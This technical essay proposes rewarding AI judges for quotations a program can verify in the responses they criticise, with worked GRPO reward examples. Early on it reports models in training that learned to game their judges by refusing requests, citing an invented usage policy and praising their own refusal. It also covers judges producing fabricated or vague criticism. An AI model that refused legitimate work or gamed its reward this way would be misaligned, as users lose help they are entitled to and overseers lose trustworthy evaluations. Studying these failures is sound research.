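# Rewarding AI Judges for Verified Quotations from the Responses They Criticise

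## AI judges, their written critiques and how criticism gets fabricated

An AI judge is a language model that assesses what another language model has written. It receives a question with one or two responses and returns a verdict, which is either a score for a single response or a choice between two. Many judges first write a critique, a few sentences or paragraphs on the strengths and faults of each response, and then give the verdict. Developers use judges where no simple program can grade the work. A program can check a calculation against the known result or run code against tests, but it cannot grade the quality of a condolence letter. Researchers often call these judges generative reward models because they generate text and their verdicts serve as rewards when developers train other models.

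An AI judge's critique is supposed to explain its verdict, but sometimes it attacks a sentence the response does not contain or a mistake the response does not make. One remedy is to make the judge quote the passage it objects to, and reward it in training when an ordinary program finds that passage in the response.

### From verdict to training signal

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated 0-to-9 scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. They then used these judges to train other models on about 117,000 user instructions. For each instruction, the model in training wrote eight responses, the judge scored them, and the training algorithm made the better-scored responses more likely.

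That algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each output's reward with those of the other outputs for the same prompt. If output *i* earns the reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose four outputs earn 1 and four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first four have an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first four and lowers it for every token in the other four, with limits on how far a single update can go. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so a false sentence in a rewarded output becomes more likely along with the true ones. If all eight outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the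 model learns nothing from that group.

A model in training can learn to exploit its judge's errors. Some of the models in this experiment learned to refuse the user's request, cite an invented usage policy, and add a note saying the refusal was appropriate. The large reference model scored these refusals highly, and so did GPT-4.1, the default judge of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On that benchmark, a small Llama model that had learned to do this won around 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

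### What a verdict-only reward leaves out

Developers often train the judge with GRPO too, and the eight outputs are then eight critiques, each with its verdict. Usually, human annotators have already marked the better of two responses. Under the standard rule, given in *S2J* (2025), the judge writes out its reasoning, names a preferred response, and earns 1 if that choice matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues, whose judges gave scores, used a graded reward that falls as the squared distance between the judge's score and the reference score grows, and neither formula has a term for the critique.

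Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) express this mathematically in *Judging the Justification*. Here ξ is the question with its two responses, r is the critique, v is the verdict and v\* is the human label. The expected reward of a judge π is the average, over the training examples, of π(v\* | ξ), the probability that the judge reaches the labelled verdict. It doesn't depend on π(r | ξ, v\*), the distribution of critiques that lead to that verdict. Two judges that pick the right response equally often therefore earn the same expected reward, even if one writes careful critiques and the other writes nonsense.

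In their worked example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A divides the distance by the speed of light and gets about 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 in a unit conversion when it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. Two critiques sampled from Qwen3-8B both chose A. One identified the conversion error. The other called the five-minute result factually correct and preferred A because it kept to a "standard simplification" of the speed of light. A reward based only on the verdict gives both critiques the same score. If every verdict in a GRPO group is right, that reward neither reinforces nor discourages either critique.

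Rewarding only the final answer works much better in mathematics than in comparing two responses, because a mathematics problem has so many possible answers. A model is unlikely to reach 6.62 hours by luck, so a correct result is decent evidence of a correct derivation, but a random choice between A and B is right half the time. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnGRICH*, unreliable critiques can therefore still end in the right preference, and training then reinforces them. True-or-false and multiple-choice questions in mathematics have the same weakness. Developers usually drop such questions or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions, but they can't rewrite a comparison of two responses that way.

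### How often a right verdict comes with a bad critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured the mismatch by running models on two tasks. The first was MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference and assessed both the answer and the derivation. The second was the validation set of HelpSteer3, which contains pairs of responses along with human annotators' preferences and reasons. A simple rule checked whether each verdict matched the human preference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed each critique by how closely its points resembled those in the human critique.

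On the mathematics problems they found the mismatch "extremely low" for every model. On the preference task it was common:

| Judge | Share of correct verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters, trained as a judge) | 44.24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.10% |

When a judge's verdict was wrong, its critique was almost always flawed too. All three judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

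In these percentages, "flawed" means unlike the human critique, and a critique can differ from the human one without fabricating anything. In one illustration, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge picks the better response but gives false praise by calling both factually correct, when the annotator had found inaccuracies in the other one. In another, about consoling a friend who has lost a job, the judge nitpicks by accurately quoting the words "I'm so sorry to hear" and complaining that they might sound too somber, while the annotator's objection is that the other message brushes the friend's pain aside. A true and important criticism that the annotator left out would presumably count as flawed too. The percentages therefore don't measure how often judges fabricate, and the actual rate could be higher, since a critique can match the annotator's main points and still contain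 an invented complaint.

The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness, because a valid but unusual derivation can still pass against a reference solution, while a valid but unusual critique fails when graded on resemblance. Some of the gap between the two tasks therefore probably comes from the grading method, though it would be surprising if all of it did, given how easy it is to guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own critiques, and it scored best.

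To check their evaluation method, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared each critique's core points with those of a human critique. When asked only whether the critique was correct, without seeing the human one, it agreed with 36. GPT-4o mini, asked the same way, agreed with 13. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that it is hard for a model to spot a bad critique without a human one for comparison.

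*R-Align* (2026), by a second group, found a similar pattern using a different grader, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare a judge's reasons with reference explanations. The paper calls a right label with a wrong reason "spurious correctness". Even a 14-billion-parameter judge that the group had trained to avoid this problem showed it in roughly 15 to 29 per cent of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark.

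The quality of critiques matters because people read them and developers feed them back to models as instructions for revision. Wang and colleagues tested the second use by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite responses guided solely by a judge's critiques. On HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, the rewritten programs scored 82.32 per cent when the judge had been trained on verdicts alone and 87.20 per cent when it had also been rewarded for agreeing with human reasons.

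Training a judge only on its verdicts can also make its critiques worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human reasons into single points and measured what share of them appeared in a judge's reasons. After GRPO training on verdicts alone, the share fell from 25.05 to 21.08 per cent on general tasks and from 23.85 to 16.77 per cent on creative writing. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it to the other, rose from 17.76 to 61.97 per cent of the judge's reasons. Before training, the model mostly cited concrete evidence, such as the exact place of an error. Afterwards it shifted towards remarks like "the code has a logical error", without saying where. They attribute this to careful checking correlating only weakly with a reward for the verdict, so that training favours easier cues. Such vagueness is different from fabrication,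 but it makes fabrication harder to notice because readers have no specific passage to check.

### Invented text and invented fault

Fabricated criticism comes in two kinds. Suppose a response says, "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. On a high mountain it boils at a lower temperature."

Suppose a judge criticises a response for wrongly stating that "water always boils at 90 °C", but the response does not contain those words. The quotation is *invented text*.

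Suppose instead that the judge quotes the phrase "boils at a lower temperature" from the response and wrongly objects that the boiling point rises with altitude. This is an *invented fault*, a criticism that quotes a real passage but alleges a mistake the passage doesn't contain.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medical applications, reports that judges may misdescribe the responses they assess and may fabricate flaws, which corresponds fairly closely to the two kinds. Sun and colleagues made much the same distinction in their instructions to a model that audits critiques. A claim fails the audit if it refers to content that does not exist or evaluates existing content incorrectly. Both failures get the same mark, so the audit does not count them separately.

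If the judge has to put the alleged words in quotation marks, a string-matching program can catch invented text directly. It searches the response for "water always boils at 90 °C", finds nothing, and flags the quotation. The same search can't catch an invented fault, where the judge criticises real text for an error it doesn't contain. "Boils at a lower temperature" is in the response, so the quotation passes, and recognising that the complaint is wrong takes some knowledge of physics. Requiring quotations could reduce invented faults only indirectly. The judge copies the exact words into its critique just before assessing them, which might make it less likely to misread them, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

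### Quote, check, reward

The proposal has three steps.

1. Quote: the judge attaches to each criticism a passage copied word for word from the response under assessment.
2. Check: a program searches the response for each passage. A passage that it finds is a *verified quotation*.
3. Reward: in training, the judge earns credit for verified quotations on top of its reward for the right verdict.

Much of the appeal of a string search is its low cost, since it needs no annotator or second model. It also gives the same result every time. Rewarding agreement with human reasons requires human-written critiques, which Li and colleagues point out are included in only a small fraction of preference data. Some existing judges already quote the responses they assess. The third step rewards accurate quotation during training, so that the judge learns to do it.

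That pressure is also the reason for doubt. GRPO strengthens whatever earns the reward, and here a judge earns it for matching two strings, whether or not its complaint is sound. The judge could stop inventing text, or it could keep its unsupported complaint and copy a real sentence next to it. The bad critique in the light-travel case came close to this without any reward for quoting. It accurately reported Response B's figures of 0.0859 hours and 5.15 minutes, then called the result correct. It is therefore unclear whether the requirement would reduce fabricated criticism or only attach accurate quotations to complaints they do not support.

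## What the judge must quote and how a program checks it

Suppose a user asks, "How should I store cooked rice, and can I freeze it?" Response A reads, "Cool the rice quickly and put it in the fridge within 1 hour. Do not reheat it more than once. Eat it within 24 hours." In Response A, "1 hour" is in bold, so the raw text has asterisks around it. Response B reads, "Leave the rice on the counter until it is cold, then put it in the fridge. It keeps for up to 5 days." The judge has to compare the responses and quote whatever it objects to.

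### The quoting rule

A criticism needs a quotation when it concerns particular words, such as a false statement, a rude phrase or a wrong line in a calculation. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule to a judge that decides whether a response breaches a clause of a professional code of ethics, such as a notary's. When the judge finds a breach, it must copy the offending passage "wherever one is extractable" and add a short note linking it to the clause. The rule allows for exceptions because some faults leave no words to copy.

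A rule that covers only criticisms leaves praise unchecked. Judges fabricate praise too, as in the French Revolution example. A developer who worries about this would have to extend the rule to praise.

The program needs to know where each quotation starts and ends, which criticism it belongs to and which response it comes from. Ordinary quotation marks don't settle this, since a judge may also use them for irony or to repeat the user's question. A structured citation does. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had models answer questions from several documents and follow every claim with a small record containing a document identifier and a word-for-word snippet. They call the method FullCite. A judge's record could hold the criticism as well, with a response label in place of the document identifier:

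```
{criticism: "The deadline comes without a reason.",
 response:  "A",
 quotation: "put it in the fridge within 1 hour"}
```

If the record doesn't include the criticism, the program has to infer what each quotation supports. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Verifiable by Construction*, where fourteen models answered clinical questions and supported their claims with quotations from medical guidelines. The researchers counted each quotation only towards the nearest claim before it. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its quotations at the end of the answer, so only 49.6 per cent of its claims were counted as having one. When the researchers let each quotation count towards the five claims before it, the figure rose to 86.3 per cent.

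### The check

The program extracts the records from the critique and checks each quotation with a short function. Some debate experiments use a similar tool to mark debaters' quotations as verified.

```
for each record in the critique:
    record.result = check(record.quotation, record.response)

check(quotation, label):
    q = normalise(quotation)
    if q has fewer than 20 characters:
        return "too short"
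    if q occurs as whole words in normalise(response[label]):
        return "verified"
    if q occurs as whole words in normalise(the other response):
        return "wrong response"
    return "not found"

normalise(text):
    remove formatting symbols such as ** and #
    change capitals to lower case
    change curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones
    change each run of spaces and line breaks to one space
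    drop a full stop or comma at the very end
    return text
```

Normalising is meant to remove only differences that don't affect the meaning, but it is easy to overdo. A program that deletes all punctuation treats "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" as the same. Removing every asterisk turns the code `2*3` into `23`, and converting to lower case merges variable names that differ only in their capitals, so a developer whose judge reads code should normalise less. Without the whole-word condition, the quotation "safe for children under five" would pass against a response containing "unsafe for children under five".

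*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives a reason to check quotations with a string search rather than a second model. It tested models on legal citations, some of which pointed to the wrong page of the right case. Most of these wrong-page citations included a quotation supposedly taken from the cited page. GPT-5 caught 55.5 per cent of the wrong-page citations. In 92 per cent of those it missed that included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a string search of that page would have exposed the error.

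During training, the program should keep a quotation that fails the check and report the result, because deleting the quotation would hide the failure from the reward. Deletion suits a finished product. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used it when they had a model extract legal references from Italian tax-court judgments. Their program converts the references in the judgment and in the model's output to standard identifiers, then deletes from the output any reference that it can't find in the judgment.

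### Why approximate matching is risky

Models often copy a passage almost correctly, so some programs check quotations with an approximate matcher, which computes how similar two strings are and accepts any pair above a threshold. The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), which concerns small models that answer from retrieved passages, labels a quotation "exact" at a similarity of 0.8 or more.

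A similarity threshold can't reliably separate misspellings from errors that change the meaning. The sentence "The maximum safe dose is 40 mg each day." has 40 characters. If a judge copies it with "90 mg", 39 of them still match, a similarity of 97.5 per cent. A one-letter misspelling of "maximum" gives the same similarity, so no threshold can accept the misspelling and reject the wrong dose. If a judge drops the "not" from "Do not reheat it more than once", 27 of the 31 characters remain, or 87 per cent, and the percentage would be higher in a longer sentence.

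*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) catalogues errors of this size in models' readings of regulations. A pressure limit of 70 megapascals becomes 75, "shall" becomes "should", "stationary storage" becomes "all storage systems", or a condition disappears. But the paper's test of quoted evidence accepts a passage that isn't word for word if it scores at least 0.9 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, so some of these changes would probably pass.

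Misquotation matters more for a judge than for a model that answers questions, because the judge often criticises the detail it has misquoted. If a judge misreads 40 mg as 90 mg and criticises the dose as dangerous, the approximate matcher will still verify the quotation used to support that false criticism.

Approximate matching can also reject accurate quotations. The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* compares the quotation with the whole passage and calculates a score by dividing twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two strings. A perfect 40-character quotation from a 400-character passage therefore scores at most 80/440, or about 0.18, and the code labels it "inaccurate". A better matcher would compare the quotation with parts of the passage that are about as long as the quotation.

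One version of FullCite corrects near misses. If the model's snippet doesn't match the document, the program finds the most similar passage and substitutes it, as long as the two share at least 70 per cent of the distinct words they contain between them. This helps a model that answers questions, but it could do harm in a judge. Suppose the judge accuses Response A of saying "Do reheat it more than once". The program would substitute the real sentence, "Do not reheat it more than once", because six of the seven distinct words match. The critique would then quote Response A accurately but still make the false accusation. Approximate search is safer as a tool for people reviewing failed quotations, because it can show them the nearest real passage without earning the judge any credit.

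### Sentence numbers and constrained decoding

Two other methods make it impossible to misquote. In the first, a program numbers the sentences of each response, the judge writes only a number, such as A2, and the program prints that sentence. Zhang and colleagues describe LongCite, an earlier system that trains models to cite sentences in this way. Unlike copying, this method prevents the judge from quoting a misleading part of a sentence. A judge that copies text could quote "reheat it more than once" and leave out the "not" just before it, and an exact search would still verify the quotation. If the judge writes A2 instead, the program prints the whole sentence.

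The weakness of citing by number alone is that a wrong number still points to a real sentence. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer veterinary questions with copied excerpts and their line numbers. For DeepSeek V3.2, 71.4 per cent of the excerpts were on the cited lines and 77.0 per cent were somewhere in the cited source. For Mistral Small 4, the figures were 41.5 and 49.7 per cent. So about 6 per cent of DeepSeek's excerpts and 8 per cent of Mistral's were copied correctly but cited to the wrong lines. A program can catch this mistake if it has both the words and the numbers, but not if it has only the numbers.

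The other method is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, and a program can block every token that would not continue some passage of the source. Once the judge has begun a quotation from Response A with "Do not", the only permitted continuation is "reheat". FullCite has a version that tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document identifier or a snippet. If generation fails, it retries up to three times, with more randomness each time. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the retries failed around 40 per cent of the time.

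Either method guarantees that every quotation is valid, so a reward for valid quotations would be the same for every critique and give GRPO no training signal. Letting the judge copy freely and then searching the response for an exact match is better for training, because the program can detect invented quotations.

### Short, broken and repeated quotations

Very short quotations prove little. "The rice", for example, appears in both responses and would fit almost any complaint about either. FullCite requires snippets to be 20 to 512 characters long. A small drawback of a minimum is that a judge that objects only to "24 hours" must also quote the words around it.

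Ellipses are more troublesome. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, lets an ellipsis stand only for omitted text and requires every visible part of the quotation to appear word for word. Zhang and colleagues also require the parts to appear in their original order. They ignore parts shorter than ten characters and require at least two parts to remain. But their rule doesn't limit how much text can lie between the parts, so a judge could quote Response B as "Leave the rice on the counter ... for up to 5 days" and pass, although B doesn't contain that advice.

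The simplest remedy is to forbid ellipses and have the judge submit two quotations instead. The instructions must say so plainly, because some models use ellipses often. In the veterinary test, 80.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's excerpts matched exactly, rising to 92.6 per cent when Kartáč and colleagues allowed ellipses. Models also join separate passages without marking the gap. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gives a case in which GPT-5, asked for the last three sentences of a text, returned real sentences that were not next to each other in the text. Searching for the whole quotation catches this error, which a sentence-by-sentence search would miss.

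When a passage appears more than once, it is unclear which occurrence the judge is quoting. "Put it in the fridge" is exactly 20 characters long and occurs in both responses, so it passes whichever label the judge gives it. The program can count the matches and require a longer quotation until there is only one match. If both responses share the fault, the judge can file a record for each. The program must also search the two responses separately, because searching them as one text would verify a sentence from B that the judge had attributed to A.

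### One critique, five quotations

Suppose the judge makes six criticisms of the rice responses. Five carry a quotation:

| Credited to | Quotation | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "put it in the fridge within 1 hour" | gives no reason for the deadline | verified |
| A | "Do reheat it more than once" | is unsafe advice | not found |
| A | "Leave the rice on the counter" | lets bacteria grow | wrong response |
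| B | "Leave the rice on the counter ... for up to 5 days" | is dangerous | not found |
| A | "Eat it within 24 hours" | is wrong because chilled rice spoils in six hours | verified |

The sixth criticism, that neither response answers the question about freezing, has no quotation.

The first quotation passes only because the program removes the asterisks around "1 hour". The second is invented text. The third is a fair complaint about B that the judge has attributed to A. The fourth joins two real fragments into advice that B never gave. The fifth quotation is accurate, so the program verifies it even though the judge invented the fault.

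The program finds two of the critique's five quotations, so its *quote validity*, the share of its quotations that are found, is 40 per cent. Its *quote coverage*, the share of its criticisms with at least one verified quotation, is two in six, or 33 per cent. A checker that accepted 80 per cent similarity and ellipses would also have verified the second and fourth quotations, raising quote validity to 80 per cent without making any criticism more accurate.

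### How often models misquote text in front of them

Three studies from August to October 2026 measured how often models copy accurately from a text they have just been given. The figures below are percentages of the quotations each model produced:

| Study | Model | Exact match | Small differences allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anichkov and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, as a judge | 62.3 | 93.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 |
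| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 69.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 66.2 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 98.3 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 62.1 |

The figures in the last column aren't strictly comparable across studies. All three groups ignore differences in formatting, but Zhang's and Kartáč's groups also allow ellipses, and Anichkov's group counts partial matches. Still, GPT-5.4's two exact-match figures differ by 14 points, which suggests that the task and instructions matter a good deal, as well as the model.

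The first row is the most useful here because it is the only one about a judge that quotes the response it is judging. The exact search missed 506 of the judge's 1,343 quotations. Of these, 288 differed only in formatting, mostly because the judge had left out the response's formatting symbols. Another 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 were not in the response at all. The exact search therefore flagged about six quotations for every one that was absent, and a reward based on it would mostly have taught the judge to copy formatting symbols. If formatting is ignored, about 84 per cent of the quotations match. The 93.7 per cent in the table includes the shortened and reordered ones, which a careful checker should reject.

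Outright fabrication was rare in the veterinary test too. Kartáč and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the excerpts that failed to match into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications, and it agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 examples. Fabrications made up 2 per cent of excerpts or less for five of the six models, but more than 14 per cent for Mistral Small 4.

The strongest models thus have almost no room to improve at copying, and a reward for it would mainly help smaller judges. This may not hold for judges under pressure to find fault, who may copy less faithfully, because most of these models were quoting a guideline or an article to support their own answers. The figures also cover only text that the models presented as quotation. A judge can still invent content in a paraphrase, for instance by writing that Response A recommends repeated reheating when it doesn't,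 and a quotation check won't catch this unless the rule requires a quotation for that criticism.

Copying a passage accurately is also easier than choosing the right one. Yeginbergen and colleagues scored their models on citing the right document and on picking the passage that annotators had marked in it. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong choices and missed ones. With instructions alone, Qwen3-8B scored 58.08 for documents and 6.18 for passages on a set of biomedical questions, and 56.42 and 5.56 on questions from 32 professional fields. The document score was higher in every FullCite setting they tried, though the gap was often much smaller.

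The experiment used only two small open models, and its design accounts for some of the gap. A document contains many passages to choose from, and a model gets little credit for choosing a suitable one that the annotators didn't mark. A judge's comparable tasks are to name the right response, usually one of two, and to find the words that contain the fault. If judges also find the second task harder, a string search won't help them with it.

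### Faults that no quotation can show

The sixth criticism of the rice responses is true, but neither response contains anything to quote for it. Omissions are the clearest example of faults that a judge can't quote. Anichkov and colleagues found many of them in professional writing, where a code may require a specialist to state something. Their example is a client statement that combines costs the code requires the specialist to itemise. Of their 279 test requests that conflicted with a code, 130 concerned this sort of obligation, but they report how often quotations matched for only the clauses that prohibit something. Poor structure is also hard to quote, because each sentence may be fine even when the order is bad. Some errors are spread over many steps of an argument, none of which is wrong by itself.

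If only quoted criticisms earn credit, a judge may come to report only the faults it can quote. The rule therefore needs to accept substitutes for an ordinary quotation when a fault cannot be quoted.

When a response ignores an instruction, the judge can quote the instruction. In the rice example, it would copy "and can I freeze it" along with a few more words of the question, and the program would search the question instead of the responses. This catches a judge that invents an instruction, but it doesn't show that the response ignored a real one.

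To show a contradiction, the judge can quote two passages that conflict. The program checks that both appear in the same response and in different places. The judge can also use two quotations to show some errors that spread over several steps. For example, if a budget starts from twelve months' rent and later divides the total by ten, the judge can quote both lines. A model or a person has to decide whether the two passages really conflict.

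The position of each match, which the search already provides, can support complaints about structure. For example, if a judge says the answer comes too late, it can quote the answer, and the program can report that the quotation begins 1,800 characters into a 2,000-character response.

For a plain omission, the judge must state that something is missing, and a separate check then tests that claim by looking for the missing content. A search for "freez" would find "freezer" and "freezing" but miss "frozen" and "keep it at −18 °C". A stronger check uses a second model to find and copy out any passage about freezing, and the same program then verifies the copy. A verified passage is good evidence against the criticism, provided it really is about freezing. If the second model finds nothing, that is weaker evidence for the criticism, since the model may have overlooked something.

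Declared absences are also the easiest substitute to abuse, because every response leaves out almost everything. A judge could truthfully complain that Response A doesn't mention brown rice or rice cookers. Developers can limit this abuse by accepting an absence only when the judge also quotes the instruction that asked for the missing material. This rule would exclude some fair complaints, such as a missing safety warning that the user didn't know to ask for.

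## Turning checked quotations into a training reward

The check gives each quotation a result, such as "verified" or "not found", but GRPO needs a single number for the whole critique. The developer therefore has to decide how much the quotations count relative to the verdict, and how to handle a critique with no quotations.

Let V be 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Let p be the critique's quote validity, c its quote coverage, and f the number of its quotations that fail the check. Four simple formulas illustrate the choices:

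| Form | Reward |
|---|---|
| Bonus | V + λp |
| Gate on validity | V × p |
| Gate on coverage | V × c |
| Penalty | V − μf |

The developer sets the weights λ and μ. With the bonus, a critique receives credit for its quotations even when its verdict is wrong, whereas with either gate, a critique with a wrong verdict receives no reward.

### One group of four critiques

Suppose the judge writes four critiques of the same pair of responses, with at most one quotation for each criticism:

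| Critique | Verdict | Criticisms | Quotations found | V | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | right | 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | wrong | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | right | 3 | none given | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B's only quotation is three words long, such as "environmental impact assessment" from a response about a dam. It passes a 20-character minimum and would fit almost any complaint about that response. D's p is 0/0, which is undefined, and choosing to set it to 0 has its own consequences.

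With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, the rewards are as follows, with the GRPO advantages in brackets:

| Critique | V alone | V + 0.5p | V × p | V × c | V − 0.25f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (+0.58) | 1.25 (+0.51) | 0.5 (+0.30) | 0.5 (+1.59) | 0.5 (−0.30) |
| B | 1 (+0.58) | 1.5 (+1.18) | 1 (+1.51) | 0.2 (+0.12) | 1 (+0.90) |
| C | 0 (−1.73) | 0.5 (−1.52) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.86) | 0 (−1.51) |
| D | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (−0.17) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.86) | 1 (+0.90) |

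Under the bonus, B scores highest with its trivial quotation. D has the right verdict, but its advantage is negative, so training makes that critique less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct output can get a negative advantage when other rewards are added to the reward for correctness. D's advantage is negative in this group whenever λ is above 0.4. Keeping λ below 1 guarantees only that a right verdict gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

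Under V × p, B wins by a larger margin, and C and D score the same, so training discourages a right verdict without quotations as strongly as a wrong verdict with three accurate ones. V × c also scores C and D the same, but it ranks A first because A has verified quotations for half its criticisms and B for only a fifth.

A may not deserve to win, since two of its four quotations are invented. V × c doesn't penalise them because coverage counts only what the program finds, so a judge that is unsure of the wording may as well guess. Validity discourages such guesses, because another quotation raises the expected value of p only if its chance of passing is higher than the current p. B's p is already 1, so validity gives it no reason to quote again.

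Both ratios also favour short critiques. Deleting B's four unquoted criticisms would raise its coverage from 0.2 to 1, and it would then beat A under every formula in the table.

The penalty has a different weakness, which is that quoting can only lower the judge's reward, because a correct quotation adds nothing under this formula. D ties for first place by quoting nothing, while A, which tried to quote four passages and got two wrong, ends up below zero. A developer could add a credit β for each verified quotation. Quoting then raises the judge's expected reward when the quotation's chance of passing is above μ/(β + μ), which is 75 per cent if the penalty is three times the credit.

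All of these numbers depend on the matching rule, and a penalty for each failed quotation is especially sensitive to it. Under an exact search, most of the penalties for the judge that Anichkov and colleagues tested would have been for differences in formatting.

### Paying for quotations only when the verdict is right

The developer can gate only the quotation bonus, so that a right verdict always earns its full point and a wrong one earns nothing. The reward is then V × (1 + λc). With λ = 0.5, the four critiques earn 1.25, 1.1, 0 and 1, and their advantages are +0.84, +0.53, −1.70 and +0.33. A ranks first, C ranks last, and D keeps a positive advantage.

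In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of condition on mathematics. They trained models with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing briefly is easier than answering correctly, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a reduction to 0.25 had a clear effect.

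They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent with GRPO. The share of answers that ran over the limit also rose, from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent.

The same thing could happen with quotations, because copying a passage is probably easier for most judges than choosing the better response. A judge might learn to copy perfectly early in training while its verdicts stop improving, and a smaller λ might not prevent this. Making the bonus conditional on the verdict seems safer, though a length limit competes with correctness more directly than quoting does.

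*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models that answer from retrieved passages, uses a longer chain of conditions. An output gets 0.5 for following the required format, and no reward at all if it doesn't. It gets another point for correctly deciding whether the passages contain enough evidence. Only an output that correctly decides they do can earn more, depending on how closely its quoted evidence and answer overlap with the reference versions. A judge's reward could follow the same order, with the verdict replacing the decision about evidence.

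### When every verdict in the group agrees

The weight λ looks like a dial for how much quotations matter, but in many groups it does nothing. Suppose C had also picked the right response. All four critiques have V = 1, and the only differences between their rewards come from the quotations. Write p̄ for the group's mean validity and s for its standard deviation. The mean reward is 1 + λp̄ and the standard deviation of the rewards is λs, so the advantage of critique *i* is

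```
Aᵢ = λ(pᵢ − p̄) / λs = (pᵢ − p̄) / s
```

and λ cancels. With λ = 0.5 the rewards are 1.25, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. With λ = 0.01 they are 1.005, 1.01, 1.01 and 1. The advantages are −0.30, +0.90, +0.90 and −1.51 in both cases. A verdict-only reward would have given four zeros, so the quotation term alone now drives what the judge learns from this group.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this result for a small mathematics model. Their model earned +1 when its answer matched the most common answer in its group and −1 when it didn't, plus an adjustment of at most ±0.05 for properties of its token probabilities. The adjustment could never lift a disagreeing answer above an agreeing one. But when every answer in a group agreed, dividing by the standard deviation scaled these tiny differences up to full-sized advantages. Their program adds a millionth to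 the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and λ would have to be nearly that small to have any effect in such a group. In groups with mixed answers, λ generally doesn't cancel.

Agreement becomes more common as the judge gets better. If each of eight critiques has an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching the right verdict, all eight are right in 17 per cent of groups. At 90 per cent, all eight are right in 43 per cent of groups. Real groups probably agree more often than these figures suggest, since some pairs are easy and others hard. So even if a developer picks a small λ to keep quotations in a minor role, quotations may supply much of the training signal by the end of training.

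The gates don't prevent this. If every verdict in a group is right, V × p equals p, and the advantages are the same as under the bonus. If every verdict is wrong, both gates give every critique zero, so the group provides no training signal. The bonus would instead train the judge to quote more accurately in support of a wrong verdict, which is a good reason to prefer a gate.

The quotation term can also have no effect. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a factor which multiplies every correct output's reward equally cancels out when the rewards are normalised. If all the critiques with right verdicts have p = 0.8, V × p gives the same advantages as V alone.

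Dividing by the standard deviation also exaggerates small slips. Suppose eight critiques all have correct verdicts and twenty quotations each. If seven have every quotation verified and the eighth has one failure, the eighth has a p of 0.95 and an advantage of −2.65. Its advantage would be the same if all twenty of its quotations had failed, because the size of the gap cancels out when the other seven scores are equal. If the one failure comes from a formatting symbol that the checker mishandled, training strongly penalises a good critique.

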